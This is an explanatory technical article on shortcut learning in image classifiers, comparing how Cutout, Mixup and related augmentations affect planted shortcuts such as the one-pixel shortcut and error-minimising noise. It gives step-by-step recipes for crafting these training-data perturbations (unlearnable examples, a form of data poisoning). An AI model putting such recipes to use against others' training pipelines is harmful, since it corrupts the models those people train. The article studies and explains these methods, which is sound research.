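# How Mixup, Cutout, RandAugment and adversarial training change a model's reliance on local and global image shortcuts

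## What shortcuts are and how reliance on them is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from large numbers of labelled examples. The examples do not mark which part of the picture the label refers to, so the network can instead use some other property that happens to go along with the label. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training images but not in the images the model has to handle later. The error stays hidden until the model is given a picture without the shortcut. The features of the object itself, which stay predictive when the shortcut is gone, are the core features.

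A standard example of a shortcut is the grass in photographs of cows. Most of these photographs show pasture, so green ground predicts the label "cow" rather well. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three cow photographs through a commercial tagging service. It returned "cow" with 99% confidence for the animal in an alpine pasture, but no cow label among its top five for the two photographs taken by the sea. Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports a larger experiment with fixed wildlife cameras, where the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. A classifier got 19.06% of animal images wrong at camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new locations in the same region. Background is probably not the whole cause, because cropping the pictures to the animal cut both error rates by more than half but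 still left the rate at new locations more than twice as high (19.56% against 8.14%).

Researchers can also plant a shortcut on purpose. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Within each class, the changed pixel had the same position and colour in every image. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, normally classifies about 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After training on the altered images, it classified 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

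This is the idea behind unlearnable examples, which are images altered before publication so that a model trained on them does badly on unaltered images. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed them to keep personal photographs out of commercial models. Their method adds error-minimising noise (EM noise), a faint whole-image perturbation optimised to make the training loss easy to reduce. The protector alters and publishes the images, and can change nothing afterwards. The trainer collects the images and controls everything else, including the network and the training procedure. Papers differ on which party they treat as the attacker. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call the protector the defender and the trainer the adversary, while Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, call the protector's step the attack. *SoK*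 also uses the word "shortcut" only for patterns made without gradients, which would exclude EM noise. In the wider and more common sense, EM noise and the single pixel are both shortcuts.

### Why training settles on the easy cue

For each image, a network outputs a probability for every class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. Each step of gradient descent shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is *p* − 1, so the image changes the parameters less as *p* approaches 1. With ten classes, *p* starts near 0.1, and the derivative has magnitude 0.9. Once *p* reaches 0.99, the magnitude is 0.01, which is ninety times smaller.

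A cue that looks the same in every image of a class pushes the parameters in the same direction each time, so *p* rises quickly. Core features vary with pose, lighting and breed, so the model takes longer to learn them. By the time they could affect its predictions, little loss is left to drive that learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a review by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), identifies both factors: a loss that lets learning stop once a simple predictor suffices, and an optimiser biased towards simple functions.

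Planted cues can be very simple. Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, to EM noise without the photographs, and it reached 100% training accuracy. The same kind of model reached only 49.9% on the clean CIFAR-10 images.

An experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how completely an easy cue can displace a harder one. Each image had a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck, so either half was enough to classify it. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But when trained on the combined images, all four network designs tested relied on the digit, and swapping the vehicles at test time did not change their output. On synthetic data, small networks relied on a simple cue that was right 95% of the time, although more complex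 cues in the same data were always right. Both datasets are highly artificial, and the cues in photographs are rarely so cleanly separated, but the results show that networks can rely on a simple cue even when a more complex one is more reliable.

### Extent and strength

A local shortcut occupies a small area, such as one pixel or a corner patch. Geirhos and colleagues describe a natural example, a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible on their X-ray scans. A global shortcut, such as faint noise, a colour tint or a blur pattern, covers the whole image. Many natural cues fall in between, such as grass that fills much of the frame but not all of it.

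A cue's extent is where it sits in the image, and its strength is how much a trained model comes to rely on it. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Wu and colleagues chose their pixel by searching for the position and colour that would stand out most consistently across a class. Accuracy on clean images was 15.56% with that pixel. When they drew the position and colour at random instead, it averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The two shortcuts have the same extent but differ in strength. With EM noise, which changes every pixel, the same network scored 19.58%, close to its result with the chosen pixel.

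A cue's extent can contribute to its strength, though. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They drew images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, and varied how reliably each shape's colour predicted the label. A ResNet-18 tended to rely on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. So a bigger cue is stronger, other things being equal, but a single pixel at full contrast and noise of a few brightness levels differ in contrast as well as extent.

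This complicates any comparison of augmentations. If one disrupts a pixel shortcut but not a noise shortcut, the reason may be where the cues are in the image, or that one cue was weaker to begin with. The terms "local" and "global" have been ambiguous in this way for some time. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) planted a conspicuous local shortcut and a subtle global one, so the two differed in visibility as well as extent.

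### The size of a perturbation

A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a list δ of 3,072 differences. Three norms are in common use for its size:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the total Euclidean change, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ0 is the number of values that change at all. Some authors count pixels instead of values.

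A perturbation budget is the maximum allowed value of one of these norms. Huang and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers generally treat changes this small as invisible to people. Two simple perturbations show how much the choice of norm matters.

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
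| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The one-pixel change and the noise are practically the same size in ℓ2, but the pixel change is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞ and the noise is 1,024 times larger in ℓ0. Published protections also have different limits on how much an image can change. Among the datasets compared in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023), most keep changes within 8/255 in ℓ∞, some have a limit in ℓ2, and the one-pixel images have no limit on how much the pixel's value can change.

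### What augmentation does

Data augmentation alters the training images at random, anew on each pass through the data, usually to improve generalisation. The changes should leave the object recognisable. Small random crops and mirror flips are so routine that Wu and colleagues count them as part of standard training. The effect of an augmentation on a shortcut depends on what it does to the cue. If it spoils the cue in enough of the images, the cue is no longer sufficient, so the loss stays high and training keeps moving the model towards core features. If the cue survives, the shortcut works much as before. An augmentation that damages the object more than the cue could even increase reliance on the cue.

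Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images, with the labels averaged in the same proportion. Cutout blanks out a square at a random position in each image. RandAugment applies a few random operations from a fixed list, such as rotation, shearing and changes of colour or contrast. Adversarial training perturbs each image, within a fixed size limit, to raise the model's current loss, and then trains on the result. It began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a trained model misclassify it. Because it alters training images, like the other three methods, several authors treat it as an augmentation.

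### Clean test accuracy

The standard way to measure reliance on a shortcut is to train a network on images that contain it, test the network on images that do not, and compare the score with that of the same network trained on clean images. Testing only on images with the shortcut would not reveal this reliance. The one-pixel model of Wu and colleagues scored 99.97% on its training images with the pixel in place and 15.48% on the same images without it.

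On CIFAR-10 the scale runs from 10%, which is chance, to roughly 94%, which is normal for a ResNet-18. A score near the top means that the training procedure stopped the model from relying on the shortcut, and a score near the bottom means that it didn't. The top of the scale depends on the procedure. On clean data, Wu and colleagues got 94.77% with Cutout but only 82.72% with adversarial training, which lowers accuracy even when there is no shortcut. A score of 80% would therefore be almost a full recovery under adversarial training but well short of one under Cutout.

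The timing of the measurement during training also matters. When Huang and colleagues gave every image in a class the same random noise, clean accuracy was good early on but collapsed after about the fifteenth pass through the data, so stopping early would have kept a useful model.

A low score doesn't prove that the network learned nothing about the objects, because clean test accuracy measures what the network's answers depend on, and its inner layers may contain much more information. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on protected images and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 clean images. An untrained network treated this way reached 35.97% accuracy. One trained on one-pixel images reached 47.70% at its best point in training, and one trained on noise designed to raise the loss (the reverse of EM noise) reached nearly 70%. One trained with EM noise fixed for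 each class reached 34.09%, slightly below the untrained network.

### Moving the shortcut at test time

A more direct test keeps the shortcut but changes which class it indicates. Dagaev and colleagues worked with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and built three test sets. Every image carries its own class's training shortcut in the congruent set, the other class's shortcut in the incongruent set, and no shortcut in the neutral set. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores near 100% on congruent images and near 0% on incongruent ones. A model that does not use it scores the same on all three sets, whatever its overall accuracy, so the gap between congruent and incongruent accuracy distinguishes reliance on the shortcut from general weakness.

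The test is most useful when only some of the training images contain the shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues put the shortcut in 30% of their training images, so a network has to learn core features for the other 70%. It can then do fairly well on neutral images while still following the shortcut wherever it appears, so clean accuracy alone would not reveal this reliance.

In a ten-class version of the test, Wu and colleagues moved the planted perturbations onto other images and counted how often the network's answer matched the perturbation's class instead of the picture's. The rate was about 10%, which is chance, for a network trained on clean images, 48.97% after training on EM noise and 72.43% after training on one-pixel images. The two shortcuts differ much more on this measure than in clean test accuracy, which was 19.58% for EM noise and 15.56% for one-pixel images. Wu and colleagues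 did not repeat the test for networks trained with Mixup, Cutout, RandAugment or adversarial training, and compared those methods by clean test accuracy.

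## Two engineered shortcuts, whole-image noise and a single pixel

EM noise changes every pixel a little, while the One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) changes one pixel as much as the colour scale allows. Because researchers plant these cues themselves, they know exactly what the shortcut is and which images contain it, which is rarely true of a natural shortcut such as grass. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on both, with and without each augmentation, and later sections rely heavily on their results. How the cues are made matters for interpreting those results, partly because EM noise comes in two forms that respond differently to augmentation.

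### Optimising the noise

EM noise is the reverse of an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues search for perturbations that lower the loss, and train a network on the perturbed images as they go. The objective is

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where x is an image, y its label, f a network with parameters θ, and L the training loss. Both minimisations act on the same quantity, hence the name "min-min". On CIFAR-10 the procedure for giving each image its own noise runs as follows:

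1. Take a ResNet-18 with random initial parameters and train it for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Keep the network fixed and improve the noise. For each image, compute how the loss depends on every pixel value, move each value by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any total change larger than 8/255. Do this twenty times.
3. Return to step 1, unless the network now misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

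Huang and colleagues deliberately keep the training in step 1 short, because a network trained for longer could lower the loss by learning the objects, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce. With only ten training steps between rounds, most of the reduction has to come from the noise, so the noise becomes a pattern that a barely trained network can already use.

This version of the noise is sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each of the 50,000 training images. Class-wise noise uses only ten perturbations, one for each class. To make it, Huang and colleagues go through a fifth of the training images, and each image contributes one small update to the pattern for its class. Class-wise noise takes less computation to produce and is somewhat stronger. A ResNet-18 trained on it scored 16.42% on clean test images, against 19.93% for sample-wise noise. But it is easier to discover,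 because averaging the images of a class reveals their shared pattern.

Class-wise noise obviously predicts the label. The sample-wise case is less clear. Huang and colleagues saw no explicit link between noise and label there, and argued that images with a very low loss contribute almost nothing to training. This can't be the whole explanation, since a low training loss only keeps the network from learning about objects if something other than the objects produces it. Random noise drawn separately for each image does not prevent this learning. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured 94.11% clean accuracy after training with such noise, against 94.45% without it. The optimised noise must therefore have something in common within each class, and the perfect fit that Yu and colleagues obtained with a linear model confirms this.

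### Searching for the pixel

OPS requires no network at all. For each class, Wu and colleagues consider all 32 × 32 positions and eight target colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. That gives 8,192 candidates. They score each candidate in three steps:

1. For every image in the class, add up the absolute differences between the pixel's present colour values and the target values. This is the deviation, which lies between 0 and 3.
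2. Compute the mean and the variance of the deviation over the class.
3. Divide the mean by the variance.

The candidate with the highest score wins, and the protector writes its colour into its position in every training image of the class.

The score is the mean change divided by its variance, so it favours changes that are large and consistent. Suppose one candidate changes the pixel by 2.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another changes it by 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The scores are 2.4/0.09 ≈ 27 and 2.5/0.36 ≈ 7, so the smaller but steadier change scores higher. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the score, whereas doubling the average change only doubles it. The search therefore mainly selects a pixel position where photographs of the class resemble each other, and a colour far from what is usually there.

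The score is a heuristic because it uses only the images of one class and does not check whether other classes often have the same colour at that position. Computing it takes about 30 seconds for the whole dataset, compared with about half an hour for EM noise. Even a search on 1% of the images found pixels that reduced clean accuracy to 32.87%.

### Accuracy under standard training

Wu and colleagues found that both cues affect other networks much as they affect the ResNet-18 (clean test accuracy in %):

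| Network | Clean data | OPS | EM noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| LeNet-5 (small, early design) | 70.27 | 22.19 | 26.98 |
| CVT-7-4 (compact vision transformer) | 87.46 | 18.21 | 27.60 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10 | 11.45 | 23.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08 | 12.76 | 23.96 |

EM noise does the most damage to the ResNet-18, which has the same design as the network used to help produce the noise. The effect of OPS does not depend on such a match. OPS also works on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels, changing one of the 50,176 pixels in each image reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.18% to 9.68%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

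Whether OPS is a stronger shortcut than EM noise, as the table seems to show, depends on the form of EM noise. The table's 19.58% for EM noise is close to what Huang and colleagues got with sample-wise noise, which suggests that Wu and colleagues used that form. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurements, a ResNet-18 scored 24.56% with sample-wise noise, 15.35% with OPS and 14.49% with class-wise noise. Class-wise EM noise and OPS are therefore about equally strong under standard training. Results for the same kind of noise can also differ by about five points between laboratories, so small gaps between published results mean little.

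### Moving the perturbations to other images

The test in which Wu and colleagues moved perturbations to other images shows what the networks learned in place of the objects. Each moved perturbation keeps its own class as the label, so a network that classifies by the object should agree with the label only about one time in ten. The full results cover three ResNet-18 networks and five versions of the training images (accuracy in %):

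| Test images | Trained on clean data | Trained on EM noise | Trained on OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.96 | 25.16 | 15.48 |
| With EM noise | 94.00 | 99.99 | 15.54 |
| With EM noise from another image | 9.97 | 48.97 | 10.15 |
| With OPS | 99.52 | 25.07 | 99.97 |
| With OPS from another image | 9.82 | 10.35 | 72.43 |

The network trained on clean data still recognises 94.00% of the images with EM noise and 99.52% of those with OPS, so neither perturbation hides the object. The networks trained on EM noise and on OPS could therefore have learned from the object, but they made little use of it. When its own cue is added to a different image, each network often predicts the class that the cue accompanied in training, but neither responds to the other's cue.

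The 72.43% figure may well be too low. Wu and colleagues define the one-pixel perturbation as the target colour minus the pixel's original colour. If they added the difference computed from one image to another, as their formula implies, the pixel would reach the target colour only where both images originally had the same colour. The network would then have been tested on many images whose pixel was slightly the wrong colour.

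The figure for EM noise stays below 100% for a different reason. The optimisation fits each perturbation to one image, so the cue may partly consist of the combination of noise and image. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) supports this with a similar test on several protections, including a variant of EM noise designed to withstand adversarial training. A network trained on this variant followed the moved noise only 17.71% of the time, compared with over 95% for some other kinds of noise. Yet it classified only 20.02% of the clean training images correctly. A network can therefore lose the ability to classify clean images without learning a cue that works on any picture.

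### Position, colour and area

OPS holds both position and colour constant within a class. Wu and colleagues varied them separately. When they kept the chosen position but gave the pixel a random colour in each image, clean accuracy was 46.22%. When they kept one colour per class but let the position vary, it was 85.34%, not far below normal. In the second test, they changed the pixel in each image that was furthest from the assigned colour, and they added two colours to the eight so that each of the ten classes had its own. With randomly chosen pixels that stayed constant within each class, accuracy averaged 50.67%, more than three standard deviations above the searched pixel's 15.56%.

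Position clearly matters more than colour. A probable reason is that a single black or red pixel can occur anywhere in a photograph, so its colour is weak evidence of the class, whereas an odd value in a place where the class normally looks uniform is much rarer. The position does not have to be exact. Standard crops shift the pixel a little and flips mirror it in about half of the training images, yet the shortcut still works.

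A larger cue can work without a constant position. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues confined class-wise EM noise to a square patch placed at random in each image, with the same 8/255 limit as before. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels left clean accuracy at 87.23%, but one of 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, reduced it to 19.19%. The effect did not grow steadily with size (24 × 24 pixels gave 26.42%), and they generated new noise for each patch size, so the noise changed along with the area. Few other experiments vary a cue's area while keeping its contrast limit the same. Faint noise needs a fair amount of area to become a strong shortcut, while a single pixel apparently works despite its size because it has high contrast and a constant position.

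### Explanations for the strength of these cues

The most influential explanation is linear separability. Perturbations are linearly separable if a weighted sum of pixel values for each class is enough to tell the classes apart. Yu and colleagues found this property, at least approximately, in every protection they examined, but it could have been a by-product of the optimisation, so they made noise that had it by design. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered points around it, and enlarged each coordinate of a point into a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Producing the noise took under three seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise, at an ℓ2 size of about 1.3, scored 13.54% on clean images, compared with 94.69% normally. OPS also fits the explanation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear model on OPS images, and it classified all of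 them correctly. The altered pixel was clearly visible in the model's weights.

A shortcut does not have to be linearly separable, however. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, autoregressive noise, in which a rule computes each value from its neighbours. A one-dimensional rule might make each number the average of the previous two, so that 4 and 8 are followed by 6, 7, 6.5 and so on. A filter that averages two neighbouring numbers and subtracts the next one then gives zero along the whole sequence, whatever the first two numbers were. The actual noise uses a 3 × 3 window, in which eight values determine the ninth, and each class has its own coefficients for each colour channel. The starting values are random, so the noise differs from image to image.

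A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it can detect such a rule easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues demonstrated this by setting the weights of a three-layer network by hand so that it classified the noise perfectly. A linear model gives each pixel one fixed weight, which does not help when the value at that pixel is as likely to be positive as negative in every class. They found that a linear model could fit only 39.58% of the autoregressive noise, compared with 53.88% of clean photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with the noise scored just 13.77% on clean ones. So a cue has to be easy for the network being trained to learn, but it does not have to be linearly separable.

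Zhu and colleagues raise a second objection. If EM noise were only a linear shortcut, it should reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at least as much as a deep network's. But training on EM noise instead of clean data lowered their linear classifier's accuracy on clean images from 39.13% to 32.09%, while a ResNet-18's fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. The linear classifier had less accuracy to lose, but it still kept about 76% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with about 17% for the ResNet-18.

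They propose mutual information instead, which measures how much information one variable carries about another and is zero when the two are independent. They estimate it between a network's internal features for a clean image and those for its altered version. The estimate is 0.71 for a network trained on clean data, 0.67 with random noise, 0.64 with EM noise and 0.56 with autoregressive noise. Over ten kinds of noise, the fall in mutual information has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the fall in accuracy, compared with only 0.03 for the linear separability of the noise.

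This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The ten kinds of noise include random noise, which does almost nothing, and the paper's own method, which was designed to reduce mutual information. Without those two, the correlation falls to about 0.57. The figure for linear separability is also weak evidence, because a linear model fits seven of the nine kinds of noise in that comparison with more than 92% accuracy, so their order means little. Low mutual information could also be a consequence of the shortcut and not its cause, since a network that relies on the noise will have different features for an image with and without it. The paper's method brings a ResNet-18 down to 9.95%, but a linear model also fits its noise almost perfectly (99.89%), so it is a poor test between the two explanations. Neither comparison includes OPS.

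Liu and colleagues argue for a different linear account, in which the noise makes the deep network itself behave more like a linear model. They estimate this by shifting every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss and recording how far accuracy drops, reasoning that one such step works best on a nearly linear function. With half of the training data perturbed, the drop was larger for all eight protections they tried, including autoregressive noise. However, the measure is indirect, because a network that has learned to respond to faint noise would be easier to disturb with faint noise whether or not it had become more linear.

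Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions near its starting point, since the shortcut solution is nearer. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the parameters had moved a much smaller distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) with OPS than with clean data. But another of their observations is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A network first trained on clean data still learned the shortcut when they then trained it on one-pixel images. Such a network already classifies 99.52% of those images correctly, so a good solution was available very close to its starting point. Perhaps the learning rate was high enough to push the network away from that solution, but they did not test this.

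None of these explanations is enough to predict whether a cue will survive augmentation, as one of Yu and colleagues' experiments shows. They generated their synthetic noise again without enlarging the coordinates into blocks, so each pixel had its own independent value. The noise was still linearly separable, but a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary crops and flips now reached high accuracy on clean images. A crop that shifts the picture by one pixel changes the noise value at almost every position, whereas blocks of 8 × 8 pixels still mostly overlap their original positions.

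## Cutout and the erasing of local cues

Cutout deletes part of the image, whereas ordinary crops and flips move a cue around the frame. This makes Cutout a fairly direct test of whether it matters how much of the image a cue covers. A mask over a quarter of the image can hide a single-pixel cue, but if the cue is noise spread across the whole image, the noise stays visible in the other three quarters.

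### The algorithm

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, proposed the method to prepare classifiers for partly hidden objects and to stop them relying on a few conspicuous features. Their first version masked whichever part of the image had produced the strongest response in the network. A mask at a random position worked just as well, so they kept the simpler method. On CIFAR-10 it has three steps, which the trainer repeats every time an image comes up:

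1. Choose one of the 1,024 pixels at random as the centre of the mask.
2. Set all three colour values to zero in the 16 × 16 square around that centre.
3. Where the square extends past the border, ignore the part outside.

Cutout leaves the label unchanged. Because the 16-by-16-pixel square can extend past the image's edge, the hidden area varies from 64 to 256 pixels. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good performance, and suggested that the network needs some images in which most of the picture is visible. They chose the mask size by trial. As the square grew, accuracy on held-out images rose, then fell until it was worse than with no mask. With the 16-by-16-pixel square, a ResNet-18's error on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 4.72% to 3.99%.

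Because DeVries and Taylor first shift the data to make zero the average colour, a mask filled with zeros is that colour rather than black. This could matter for OPS, because its eight possible colours are all extremes and an average-coloured mask matches none of them. If pixel values instead run from 0 to 1, zero is black, which is one of the eight. A black mask would leave a black shortcut pixel unchanged and would put the same colour at that position in images of other classes.

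*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), published in the same month as Cutout, introduced a close variant called Random Erasing. It alters only half of the images, chosen at random. In each, it erases a rectangle of random shape that covers 2% to 40% of the picture and always lies entirely inside the border, usually filling it with random values.

### How often the mask hides a given pixel

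MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.cutout.cutout* (2022) follows the original sampling and shows the arithmetic. With rows numbered from 0 to 31, the mask runs from eight rows above its centre to seven below, so it hides row *r* whenever the centre falls between rows *r* − 7 and *r* + 8. For a row in the middle of the image, all 16 of those positions exist, so the chance of hiding it is 16/32. The same holds for columns, so the mask hides a central pixel with probability 16/32 × 16/32, or 25%.

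For a pixel near the border, some of the 16 centre positions that would mask it lie outside the image, where the centre cannot fall. Nine remain for row 0 and eight for row 31. A corner pixel is therefore masked in between 64 (8 × 8) and 81 (9 × 9) of the 1,024 possible draws, or 6% to 8%. The average over all pixels is 19.1%. MosaicML's code also has an option that lets the centre fall outside the image, which gives every pixel the same 11.1% chance of being masked.

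Random Erasing is far more uneven. A 16 × 16 square, for example, has 17 × 17 possible positions inside the border, and only one of them covers a given corner. Since the method leaves half the images unchanged, a corner pixel disappears about 0.2% of the time and a central one about 44%. A protector who knew that the trainer used Random Erasing would be better off putting the pixel in a corner.

### The effect on the single pixel

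Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with Cutout on clean images, OPS images and images with EM noise. Cutout raised accuracy on clean test images from 15.56% to 61.68% for the model trained on OPS images, but only from 19.58% to 25.83% for the one trained on EM noise. The model trained on clean images reached 94.77%, so Cutout recovered somewhat more than half of the accuracy lost to OPS.

Although the mask misses the pixel at least three times out of four, it probably has a large effect because images the network already classifies confidently have little influence on training. If the network has learned to use the pixel and is 99% sure of the correct class whenever it is visible, the derivative of the loss has magnitude 0.01. When the mask covers the pixel, the network can only guess, and the magnitude returns to about 0.9. If a quarter of the images lack the pixel, they contribute 0.25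 × 0.9 = 0.225 to the average, against 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 from all the others, or 97% of the total. Even at an erasure rate of 7%, images without the pixel would contribute 87%. The network can reduce the loss on these images only by using other features, so it has to learn from the object.

This is an explanation, not a measured result. Wu and colleagues report final accuracies and attribute the difference, in general terms, to local augmentations making models less sensitive to local shortcuts. They did not record which images supplied the gradient. DeVries and Taylor offer some indirect support. They found more strong activations in the deeper layers of a network trained with Cutout, and took this as a sign that the network uses a wider variety of features. But they trained on ordinary photographs, and one cannot tell from the strength of an activation what the network is responding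 to.

Experiments that leave part of the training set unprotected give better support. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the images clean and added sample-wise EM noise to the rest, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% from training on the clean images alone. The network therefore still learned from the images without an easy cue, even though most images had one. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, a 2024 paper, reports 75.6% accuracy under a variant of EM noise when just 5% of the images were clean, which is a smaller share than the share of images in which Cutout hides even a corner pixel.

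By that comparison, 61.68% is rather low. One reason may be that erased images are also missing part of the object. Another may be that in the OPS training images, the pixel is absent only when a mask covers its position. A network could learn to classify images by the pixel, and to use the object only when there is a blank square in the pixel's place. Clean test images have neither the pixel nor the square, a combination that never occurs in the training images.

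The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) repeats the experiment with a mask of the same size and reports a rise from 16.53% to 89.73%, close to the 95.00% reached on clean images with the same procedure. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy under OPS rose from 11.69% to 71.36%, compared with 74.45% on clean data. The 28-point gap between the two laboratories is much larger than the usual variation. The fill value is one possible cause, since the later experiment rescales pixel values to between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes zero a mid-grey, but neither paper tests this. Cutout broke much of the one-pixel shortcut in both experiments, but it is unclear whether it breaks about half of it or nearly all.

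Ordinary cropping can also erase a pixel. The usual crop for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel margin to each side of the image and then cuts out a 32 × 32 window, so a corner pixel falls outside the window 69% of the time. If erasure restores learning, such a pixel should make a poor shortcut even without Cutout. OPS works well under standard training, so most of its searched pixels probably lie farther from the edges, where Cutout hides them 14% to 25% of the time. About 44% of all positions are within four pixels of an edge, where the crop can remove them. This may partly explain why randomly chosen pixels were so much weaker on average than searched ones, and why their results varied so widely.

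### Shortcuts of two, three and four pixels

If Cutout works by producing images with no cue, adding pixels to the cue should protect the shortcut, because a single mask has to hide all of them. For two pixels well inside the image, *a* columns and *b* rows apart, the chance that one mask hides both is (16 − *a*)(16 − *b*)/1,024. Neighbouring pixels are hidden together 23% of the time, almost as often as one pixel alone. Pixels eight rows and eight columns apart are hidden together 6% of the time, and pixels 16 or more rows or columns apart never are.

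Wu and colleagues changed up to four pixels per image. The chances in the table assume random, independent pixel positions, which may not match their method. The last two columns give the clean test accuracy they measured.

| Pixels changed | Chance that one mask hides them all | Standard training (%) | With Cutout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1% | 15.56 | 61.68 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 15.24 | 39.99 |
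| 3 | 0.8% | 9.74 | 25.42 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 9.71 | 20.15 |

Accuracy under Cutout falls steadily as complete erasure becomes rarer, as the explanation predicts. With four pixels, a mask would hide all of them only about 0.2% of the time, yet accuracy is still about ten points higher than with standard training. Those rare cases may be enough to help, since they amount to roughly 19,000 images without any cue over 200 passes through 50,000 images. Partial erasure may also help if the network has learned to rely on several of the pixels together and becomes less certain when some are missing.

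Adding pixels also strengthens the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of erasure. Accuracy under standard training drops to chance with the third pixel. Under Mixup, which blends images and has no mask, it falls from 33.13% with one pixel to 9.99% with two. Some of the decline under Cutout must therefore come from the stronger shortcut. A cleaner test would use two pixels throughout and vary only the distance between them. If erasure is what matters, Cutout should restore much more accuracy when the pixels are neighbours than when they are on opposite sides of the image.

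### Why whole-image noise survives

A Cutout mask covers at most a quarter of the image, and less than a fifth on average, so at least three quarters of any whole-image noise stays visible in every training image. The network can therefore keep its loss low without learning about the object. The visible noise is probably more than enough for this, since the class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues was still a strong shortcut on a patch covering only a quarter of the image. They optimised that noise for patches, so it is not quite the same as a whole-image pattern with a hole in it, but Cutout leaves at least three times as much area visible.

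When Huang and colleagues tested Cutout, accuracy was 19.30% for sample-wise noise and 14.62% for class-wise noise, both slightly lower than without Cutout. The six-point gain that Wu and colleagues saw is therefore small, and close to the usual variation between laboratories.

The result extends beyond EM noise. *Semantic Deep Hiding* covers seven whole-image protections that hold accuracy below 30% under standard training on CIFAR-10, including autoregressive noise and the synthetic block noise of Yu and colleagues. Adding Cutout changed accuracy by less than two points for six of them and by about seven points for the other, whereas it raised accuracy under OPS by 73 points. The seven are generated in very different ways, and autoregressive noise is not linearly separable, so they probably all resist Cutout because they cover the whole image. Greater strength can't fully explain their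 resistance, because several were weaker than OPS before Cutout. Block noise left accuracy at 19.07% and another of the seven at 29.00%, compared with 16.53% for OPS.

### A theory of what Cutout lets a network learn

There is also a mathematical account of why deleting patches helps. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, prove what a small network learns under plain training, under Cutout, and under CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. An image in their model is a list of at least eight patches, each a vector with *d* entries, and the label is +1 or −1. The patches have three kinds of content:

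- One patch contains a feature that indicates the label, such as a cat's face or a cat's tail. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare.
- One patch contains strong random noise, along with a faint trace of a common feature from a randomly chosen class.
- All the other patches contain weak random noise.

The network has two filters, one for each label. It applies both to every patch, sums each filter's responses, and subtracts one total from the other. It can fit a training image either by learning the feature or by memorising the noise in that image, but only the feature helps classify new images.

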